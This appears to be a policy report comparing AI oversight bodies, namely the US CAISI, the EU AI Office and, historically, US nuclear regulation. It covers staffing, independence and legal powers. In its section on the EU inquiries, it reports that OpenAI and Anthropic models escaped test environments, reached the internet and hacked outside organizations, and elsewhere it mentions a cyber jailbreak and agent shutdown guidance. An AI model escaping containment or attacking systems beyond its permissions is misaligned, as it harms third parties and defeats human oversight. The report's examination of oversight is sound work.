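In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the center. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed him four days into the job, and observers attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the administration had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

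The Commerce Department gives a different account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department picked someone else. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The two accounts differ on whether Burns had started, but in both, the government approved a researcher with the skills the center needs and changed its mind within days. Neither account includes any criticism of Burns's ability. The usual worry about hiring from industry is that recruits will go easy on a former employer, which a government can address by keeping them away from that employer's models. But if the White House objected to Anthropic itself, other candidates could lose the job for having worked at a company that is out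 of favour, however careful they are about conflicts of interest.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced Burns and was in charge when the center announced the three new agreements on 5 May. By the afternoon of 11 May the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Visitors got an error message and were later redirected to the center's home page. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the deletion. The reason may have been anything from a dispute over wording to a change of policy, and there is no sign that the agreements lapsed.

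On 2 June Trump signed executive order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. It also ordered a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and assigned it to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). These three would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the center to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing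 Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June. The article adds that some officials thought Trump had given a new group work that the center was already doing.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). That may be true, but the department's April statement had called Fall the center's "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks.

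In the autumn, the center was renamed a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Unlike the first renaming, this one seems to have been a change of vocabulary.

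On 8 November the center still had no permanent head. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, added that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which put the center closer to the White House than the organization chart suggested. The story attributes this to two former officials who spoke anonymously, and it doesn't name the office, so the request is less certain than the departures, which the Commerce Department confirmed.

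### What the center still publishes

The center continued to publish after the order to pause, so the Associated Press's further report that it had "stopped publishing its research" is not literally true. CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July, more than a month after the order. The center and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, on 23 July. The center later published an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and issued two guidance documents in the autumn.

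All three evaluations concern Chinese models, which is the most likely reason they were released despite the order. The government has not published its instructions, so it isn't clear whether officials exempted Chinese models from the start or relaxed the pause later. Either way, the center could still publish detailed accounts of a foreign competitor's products while its separate reports on American models remained unpublished.

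However, the order may have changed less than it seemed to. The model evaluations in NIST's list of the center's news from the year before the order are also of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. The most recent listed pre-deployment report on an American model covers the joint test with the UK institute from the end of 2024. The center had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it must have been keeping most of its results private well before anyone told it to. The order mainly removed the center's freedom to choose to publish them.

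American models still appear in the reports as a standard of comparison. GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and its cyber abilities matched those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the comparison is partly anonymous. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 was also tested on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, but the best models did so on about 20 of the flaws.

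These findings are useful, and the one about GLM-5.2 is somewhat uncomfortable for a government that wants a long lead over China. But they don't much test the center's independence from American developers.

Members of both parties complained about the pause. In a letter published on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026), Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the center continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd accepted that the NSA had expertise the government needed. But he argued that outside researchers can build on open findings, and that the center's reports had warned businesses about DeepSeek's security flaws.

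Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why the center had dropped findings on propaganda and censorship from its latest evaluations of Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Trump's own AI Action Plan had directed the center to study exactly that and to publish as appropriate. If Khanna is right, the restrictions also affected the center's reports on Chinese models. He also asked the department to justify, by 1 September, the removal of both directors, the deletion of the web page and the block on model assessments. One of his questions overstates the case by saying that the White House ousted both Burns and Fall, although he says earlier in the letter that Fall resigned.

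The guidance documents suggest that the staff remain productive. In October the center joined the NSA and CISA in writing ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take serious actions that nobody told them to take. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers monitoring, shutting an agent down and checking its containment before restarting it, and its last two practices are to notify the government and share information publicly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft released in November, is a guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

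### Money, people and reputation

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for the 2026 fiscal year. Transformer puts the total at about $15 million, because the center also has a $10 million loan spread over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal government technology and generally expects agencies to repay at least part of what they receive. A third of the year's money is therefore temporary. The UK institute has almost six times the $15 million total.

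Exact staff numbers are harder to find. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times the center's staff. If that comparison uses the UK institute's hundred or so technical staff, the center has roughly 30 people. The Associated Press reports departures but doesn't say how many people left or who they were. In an office of 30, losing three or four people who know how to test for biological risks, for example, could halt that work for months.

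Transformer describes the center as widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety. The center's testing provides some evidence of this. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the center's testers had found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another attack, could have let an outsider take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within a business day. The staff also work quickly. They finished the GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after that model did.

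Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the center. This suggests that the British testers are doing better work, or at least more of it, but part of the difference may lie in what each body tests. A tester who receives a model with its safeguards removed can learn how dangerous it could be, but can't find ways to break those safeguards. The center may also give companies findings that they aren't free to publish. Keeping results private prevents outsiders from judging how much of the gap these reasons explain, and prevents a competent office from demonstrating its competence.

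### The export-control decision

In June 2026 the center had an unusually clear opportunity to be useful. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government soon restricted it using export controls that also covered Mythos. The stated reason was a jailbreak relevant to cybersecurity, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

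The center exists to answer questions such as whether a jailbreak is serious and whether a fix works. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Yet Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence. The decision resulted from a contest among people close to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access.

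Part of the explanation is legal. A different part of the Commerce Department handles export controls, and its under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, did take part in the discussions. The center can't restrict a model, and the officials who can don't have to wait for its results or explain why they ignored them. The center also had low standing within the government. Fall had been in the job for about two months, after a false start with Burns, and ten days earlier Trump had given the main work on cyber capabilities to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA.

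Better evidence might not have changed the outcome, since the restrictions may have had as much to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic as with the jailbreak. But the center had both technical competence and early access, and the episode shows that these are not enough to give a testing body influence.

### Closer to the White House

There is a reasonable case for the informal reporting line. If the people who decide about frontier models work in the White House, a testing office three levels down in the Commerce Department will struggle to reach them. Supporters of the arrangement told the Associated Press that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The UK institute benefited from direct access to the prime minister's office in its early days. Closer ties with the security agencies could also help, because they know which attacks foreign governments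 are attempting and can handle results that would be dangerous to publish. Having the NSA's and CISA's names on the October guidance probably improved it, since companies have more reason to listen to those agencies.

Critics fear that political staff will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. There is no public example of an altered finding, but the pause is an example of muting. Cairncross, who helped order it, is a White House official, and the center's new reporting line also leads to the White House. That reporting line is informal, which makes oversight harder. Lutnick remains answerable to Congress for the center, but White House advisers seldom testify, and an unwritten arrangement leaves few documents to request. If someone in the White House told the center to drop a test, Congress might never learn whom to question.

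The security agencies pose a different difficulty because they routinely keep findings secret, often for good reasons, and they are increasingly being given more of the work. Trump has also put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Government Executive. The center's own list of tasks includes leading "unclassified" evaluations, so it is one of the few federal bodies from which the public could expect to hear about a dangerous model.

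So far the drawbacks of the new arrangement are clearer than the benefits. The center has lost some of its freedom to publish, and its budget has not increased since. The arrangement may have given it more influence, but the reporting line was only weeks old when the Associated Press described it.

### The AD-X2 affair of 1953

NIST has had a political fight over a test result before. In the early 1950s, when it was still the National Bureau of Standards, its scientists tested AD-X2, a powder made mostly of two cheap salts that a small Californian company sold to make car batteries last longer. The bureau had tested battery additives for decades without finding one that worked, and it concluded that AD-X2 didn't work either. The Post Office then took action against the company for mail fraud.

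The company's owner, Jess Ritchie, had friends in the Senate and satisfied customers. A Senate committee interpreted separate tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as supporting the product. Sinclair Weeks, a businessman who became commerce secretary in January 1953, also took Ritchie's side. He got the fraud order suspended, and in March he forced out the bureau's director, the physicist Allen Astin. Weeks complained that the bureau's scientists ignored "the play of the market place", and he thought the powder's continued sales should carry some weight.

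Scientists across the country protested, and newspapers reported that about 400 of the bureau's staff were ready to resign. In April Weeks agreed that Astin could stay while a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the battery work. He made the reinstatement permanent in August. That autumn the committee praised the quality of the bureau's tests and found that AD-X2 had no merit, but the Post Office had dropped its fraud order in August and Ritchie's powder stayed on sale. Astin remained director until 1969.

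The law did little to protect the bureau's finding on battery additives. The bureau had its own statute, dating from 1901, but its director, Astin, served at the president's pleasure, and Weeks was within his rights to want a different one. It helped more that the bureau had already made the finding public, so dismissing Astin could not withdraw it. Anybody could buy the powder and repeat the test. A scientific body with no stake in the matter could also settle the dispute in a way that Weeks found hard to reject, and the bureau's staff had colleagues outside government who made the dismissal politically damaging for him.

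The center's reports on Chinese models have some of the same protection. Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights, so another laboratory can download the model and check the center's figures. But outsiders can't get hold of an unreleased American model with its safeguards removed, and if the center doesn't publish, they won't know there is a result to defend. Burns's removal drew criticism but was not reversed, perhaps partly because there was no disputed finding for scientists to defend. Congress or the Commerce Department could copy at least part of the 1953 arrangement by giving a few outside scientists with security clearance the right to see the center's unpublished evaluations and to say publicly whether political officials had interfered with them.

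### Proposals to fix the center's role in law

Congress has considered two ways to establish the center in law. The more modest is the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorization only sets a limit, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

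Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that barred the committee from exceeding a set ceiling. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a larger sum and promised to work on it.

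The center narrowly escaped sudden abolition in early 2025, and the bill would prevent a future secretary from abolishing it by announcement. That security might also make recruiting easier. The bill calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. According to Transformer, it would otherwise leave the center's work mostly unchanged, so companies could still refuse to hand over a model. Neither Transformer nor Roll Call mentions a fixed term for the director or a right to publish. Without those protections, an administration could repeat nearly everything it did in 2026, and the AD-X2 affair suggests that a statute which merely establishes a body will not stop a determined secretary.

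The draft Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, goes further. It would authorize $100 million for the center and move it out of NIST, though not out of the Commerce Department. The center would license and oversee private organizations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to employ a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The center would become something close to a regulator of the auditors, though not of the developers, and for the first time a business would need its approval to operate. Licensing would also create a new way to influence the center, because auditors and the developers required to employ them would care a great deal about who got a license.

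The draft ran into trouble over a different provision, which would override many state AI laws. Most Democrats thought it too broad. By the summer the bill had little chance of passing whole, and its sponsors tried to move parts of it separately. Some members of the Science Committee have discussed going further and moving the center to another department, such as Energy, War or State. Their reason is that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which may sometimes conflict with finding fault in the country's most valuable products. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience of secret technical work, but a center there might publish even less.

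Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027. The last reported step for the AI Security and Innovation Act was the committee's vote in June. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January, it lapses and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Its chances in the next Congress look fair, since the committee's vote was unanimous, with Democrats in favor. The override of state laws will probably be harder to pass than before. A later Transformer article, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Such legislation would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto.

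## The European AI Office

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers that the British and American bodies lack. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2026, developers have risked a large fine if they refuse to give the Office information or access to a model. The Office therefore depends much less on companies' goodwill, but it has struggled to hire people with the skills to use that information and access.

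### A department of the Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the Office before the AI Act, the law it was meant to enforce, came into force. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect that February "as a matter of urgency", and the Act came into force in August. Kroet (2024) reported in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* that France thought the timetable premature. Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked how the Commission would pay for the Office out of an existing digital programme, and whether the Office would have enough staff, which proved to be a valid concern.

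The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, and works under that department's annual plan. It is not a separate agency like the European Medicines Agency, which has its own legal personality, management board and budget. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an annotated copy of part of the Act, gives the legal definition, under which the AI Office "means the Commission's function" of supervising AI.

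Most of the powers belong to the Commission. The Office's staff can investigate and recommend, but the Commission, which is led by politicians, decides whether to fine a company. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which is a real protection, but nothing in the Office's founding decision protects its staff from the commissioners.

*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story (McNeil, 2026), reports that recent antitrust fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump. The Commission also conducts the EU's trade negotiations, so a commissioner worried about tariffs might prefer to postpone fining an American AI company, however sound the technical case. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

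The Office must also promote AI. Under its founding decision, it has to support the faster development and use of trustworthy AI and contribute to Europe's competitiveness. On the European Commission's organization chart, one of the Office's six units handles regulation and compliance and another handles safety. The other four cover research excellence, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health. The US center has a similar mix of duties.

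The Office is nonetheless harder to abolish than either of the other two bodies. The Commission could reorganize it by changing its own decision, but the duty to enforce the Act would remain until the European Parliament and the member states changed the law. The Commission can propose such changes, and in 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act a week before the Office's new powers took effect.

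### What a developer can no longer refuse

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. It now can, in steps that the Commission's online edition of the Act sets out:

1. The Commission can request the documents that a developer has to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request sets a deadline, and under Article 91 the developer must answer.
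2. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. Article 92 also allows an evaluation to investigate "systemic risks", meaning the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause.
3. The Commission can ask the developer to comply with the rules or reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93 it can also ask for the model's restriction, withdrawal or recall.
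4. The Commission can impose a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 covers breaches of the rules themselves, refusals at any of the earlier steps, and incomplete or misleading answers.

The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before any of the first three steps. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

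More detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Testers can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it, and this access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, which the company could otherwise use to study the questions and prepare its next model for them. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if a first examination suggests a breach.

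A developer can therefore no longer lawfully refuse to hand over documents, decline an evaluation or give testers a version too slow or restricted for a meaningful test. The UK institute, by contrast, can only request this cooperation. A developer can still take the Commission to court, keep a model out of Europe, or refuse and pay the fine. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, a large sum but perhaps less than the secrets of its best model are worth to it.

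The Office's powers are less certain when a model is not yet on the market. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to the unreleased Claude Mythos only because Anthropic offered it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said access would become mandatory "where necessary" from August, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Whether that includes unreleased models depends on the scope of the Act's research exemption, which is also the main legal dispute in the Office's first inquiries.

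### Two years to reach 140 staff

The Commission originally planned for about 100 staff, 80 of them recruited and 20 transferred from its existing workforce. By May 2024 it was promising more than 140 when the Office began work on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Office took about two years to reach that number. In December 2024 the German MEP Axel Voss counted around 85 staff, only about 30 of them working on the Act, and called for more than 200. *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025) reported 100 staff by May 2025, and the Office had more than 125 that autumn. In mid-2026 Virkkunen told the Parliament that the total had passed 140.

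Over 40 of these people were in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Counting only the safety unit, between 15% and 30% of the Office is technical, though other units may also employ specialists. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the number of people who would use the new powers at 36, and McNeil reports that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. The three figures probably describe overlapping groups. By any of them, the Office has far fewer technical staff than the UK institute, which had about 90 among its 250 employees in August 2025. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the enforcement team to 160 by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech site AI Founders.

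Pay is part of the problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. These salaries compare well with academic pay but not with pay at the leading AI companies. The Commission's rigid pay scales also make it hard to copy the technical allowance that nearly doubles the base salary of the UK institute's best-paid specialists.

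The Commission is also slow to hire, with procedures that take several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from new technology, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The Office lost at least two people to the UK institute in 2025, though it had also recruited one from there. Other early recruits to its safety unit included researchers from Google and the University of Oxford.

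Staff normally have to be EU citizens, and the Office faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. The Commission can make exceptions, but the American it appointed as chief competition economist in 2023, Fiona Scott Morton, withdrew after criticism from French President Emmanuel Macron and others. A non-European candidate for a senior technical post might reasonably expect the same treatment. The UK institute recruits abroad much more freely.

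Contracts may make it harder for the Office to keep the experts it recruits. The founding decision distinguished permanent officials, drawn from DG CONNECT's own staff, from "external statutory staff", who include contract agents. EU staff rules generally limit contract agents to six years at the Commission. The Commission hired its early technology specialists on contracts of this kind, including 27 recruited in two rounds in 2024. The Office will therefore eventually lose even the specialists who want to stay, although six years is a long time in AI and would be a respectable stay at any of these institutes.

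The most embarrassing vacancy was for the lead scientific adviser, who guides the testing of models. The Commission first searched among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, objected that an official with the right credentials would be hard to find, and that good scientists would be reluctant to join an office without a strong scientific leader. The Commission then advertised the job in late 2024 and received dozens of applications, but had not filled it by May 2025.

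The AI Office made the outside appointment Petropoulos and Reddel wanted, but only as enforcement began in summer 2026, more than a year and a half after the post was advertised. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes the new adviser as a professor of verification and control, the study of how to show that a system will behave as intended. Abate is a serious scientist, but the Office had already written its rules and chosen much of its team without an adviser.

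The safety unit had no head for its first eighteen months. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the post went to an official with two decades of experience in digital policy. Someone who knows how the Commission works may be what a new enforcement unit needs, if it has strong scientists at the next level down.

### Borrowing experts to run the tests

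The Commission can make up for some of these gaps by appointing outsiders to evaluate models on its behalf. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on subjects such as cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI. It can also draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, appointed on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Besides advising, the panel can alert the Office to a systemic risk, which gives the Office grounds to evaluate a model, and can ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work.

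These arrangements give the Office access to people it could not afford to employ full-time. They also shift part of the revolving-door problem from the Office's staff to outside experts. The Commission has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests, and the developer can object to the appointment. But firms that test frontier models usually get their experience by working for the developers. Applying the 12-month test strictly may therefore exclude many of the most capable evaluators, while a looser approach could let a company's recent contractor inspect it.

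The Office can also buy only some of the expertise it needs, because its own staff still have to decide what to test and recognize a poor evaluation. A regulator whose staff can't do this will depend on consultants instead of developers.

### Who shaped the code of practice

The Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and a code of practice explains how to meet them. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers who choose not to sign it must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. Anyone who influenced the code therefore influenced much of what the Office now checks.

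The Commission appointed 13 outside experts in September 2024 to lead the drafting. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI. About 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops. The Commission missed its deadline of 2 May 2025, and an official told Kroet that many participants had asked for longer consultations. The final text appeared in July, about three weeks before the rules it explained began to apply.

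Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that model developers had been given privileged access. The developers had attended special workshops with the experts leading the drafting, while civil society groups had far fewer chances to be heard. Campaigners and several MEPs also objected when the third draft made it optional for developers to assess some risks to fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination.

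The Commission had promised to share the minutes of the separate workshops with the other participants, and had said it met developers separately because the code was mainly addressed to them. That is a fair reason to consult developers closely, especially since the office had only about 30 people working on the Act in late 2024 and needed to learn how companies test their models. But it doesn't address the complaint that the other participants had less opportunity to correct what the companies told the drafters.

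To show capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, the critics would have to show that special access moved the text away from the public interest, not just that companies had it. The third draft is their best evidence. But the drafters may have had their own reasons for focusing on catastrophic risks, and threats to fundamental rights were still among the systemic risks that the Commission listed when enforcement began. Large American companies criticized the drafts as too restrictive, and Meta refused to sign the final version, though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the 27 companies that had signed by mid-September 2025. Industry probably weakened parts of the code but didn't get everything it wanted.

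Civil society groups had a similar complaint about the Advisory Forum, a body of outside interests that advises on the Act. Applications closed in September 2025, but in April 2026 Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* protested that the forum still did not exist. The Commission appointed it on 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

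The Office's first serious case came shortly before 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel answers. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked three outside organizations during testing.

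The European AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, describes the Office's approach until then as very cooperative. In October Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The Office asked, for example, whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

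Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, adds that both companies had already voluntarily given the Office documents, which it judged insufficient. This is the best evidence so far that legal power can add to a regulator's knowledge, since a body that relied on voluntary disclosure would have had to persuade the companies to send more. The episode also reflects reasonably well on the Office's competence, because its staff noticed that the documents left important questions unanswered.

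By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company, though Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that it might do so that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Office had therefore not yet used its power to examine a model itself in these cases. It learned of the escapes when the companies disclosed them, and most of what it has found out since has presumably come from the companies too.

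The threat of a fine for misleading answers is useful only if the Office can recognize them. To check answers, the Commission can also interview company staff during an investigation, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. A few well-placed engineers might tell the Office more than long documents would, but it needs people who know what to ask them.

The Office may also lack jurisdiction. The Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release. Lawmakers wanted to protect innovation and the freedom of science, according to the Act's preamble, published online by the Future of Life Institute. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover either incident because both happened during testing.

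The argument is strong for a model that nobody outside the company can yet use, but one of the escaped models was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on the European market, the exemption for work before release would be hard to apply. A company's use of a model for its own everyday work may also amount to putting it into service. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

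The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An accidental escape fits that definition badly, even though the agents attacked real computers.

If the lawyers are right, the Office could compel answers only once a model reaches the market or goes into service. Both companies' models caused their damage during testing, when the UK institute often sees new models by invitation.

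## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors in the United States. It has never had to rely on voluntary access, because nobody may run a commercial reactor without its license and its inspectors work inside every plant. It also began with a full staff of experienced specialists, which the AI bodies have struggled to get. Those specialists came from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

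### Promoter and regulator in one

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting and regulating it. In 1955, one of its commissioners warned that the new technology might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation" (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026, *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*). The next year, the AEC's chairman told Congress that he had already agreed to attend the groundbreaking for Fermi 1, a new type of reactor near Detroit, although the safety review wasn't finished. The AEC's expert advisory committee found too little information to conclude that the reactor would be safe, but the AEC granted the construction permit anyway. Two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted, though no radiation escaped.

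The AEC did separate the two jobs internally. From 1961 its regulatory staff had their own director, who reported straight to the commissioners. According to a short official NRC history, the staff imposed many requirements against the industry's wishes. But the commissioners above them were still responsible for promoting nuclear power. There were also too few staff for the work. Between 1965 and 1970 their number grew by about 50%, while their licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%. The average review of a construction permit went from about a year to more than 18 months.

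### The emergency-cooling hearings

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before it melts. In 1967 an Atomic Energy Commission task force concluded that a melted core could break through the containment building, which engineers had treated as the last line of defense. Public safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, but there was very little experimental evidence that it worked.

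The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s, but it moved money from that project and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor, which AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg called a national priority. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept about 90% of the emergency water from reaching the core, and that water ran out through the break. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but nobody had predicted the result, so it cast doubt on the calculations behind existing licenses.

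The AEC tried to settle the matter quietly. For a time it withheld the results even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, and in June 1971 it published interim safety criteria before its task force had finished its work. Two specialists on the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had advised against relying on the calculations that supported the criteria. Scientists at the AEC's laboratories also had doubts.

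Public hearings began in January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974) pointed out in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* that the hearing board consisted of AEC employees. They made the technical case for 60 citizens' groups against the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers and 18 utilities. The hearings took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. Under questioning, the AEC's own experts disagreed about whether the criteria were adequate. The final rule made small but important changes to the criteria.

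Later tests in Idaho were mostly reassuring about emergency cooling, so the AEC may have been right about the equipment, though it could not have known that in 1971. Its staff were skilled enough to see the problem, and some of them said so, but their superiors were protecting a breeder reactor program and facing utilities that demanded licenses. The public learned how far the experts disagreed because outsiders could question them under oath. None of the AI institutes has a comparable procedure.

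### A new agency with the old staff

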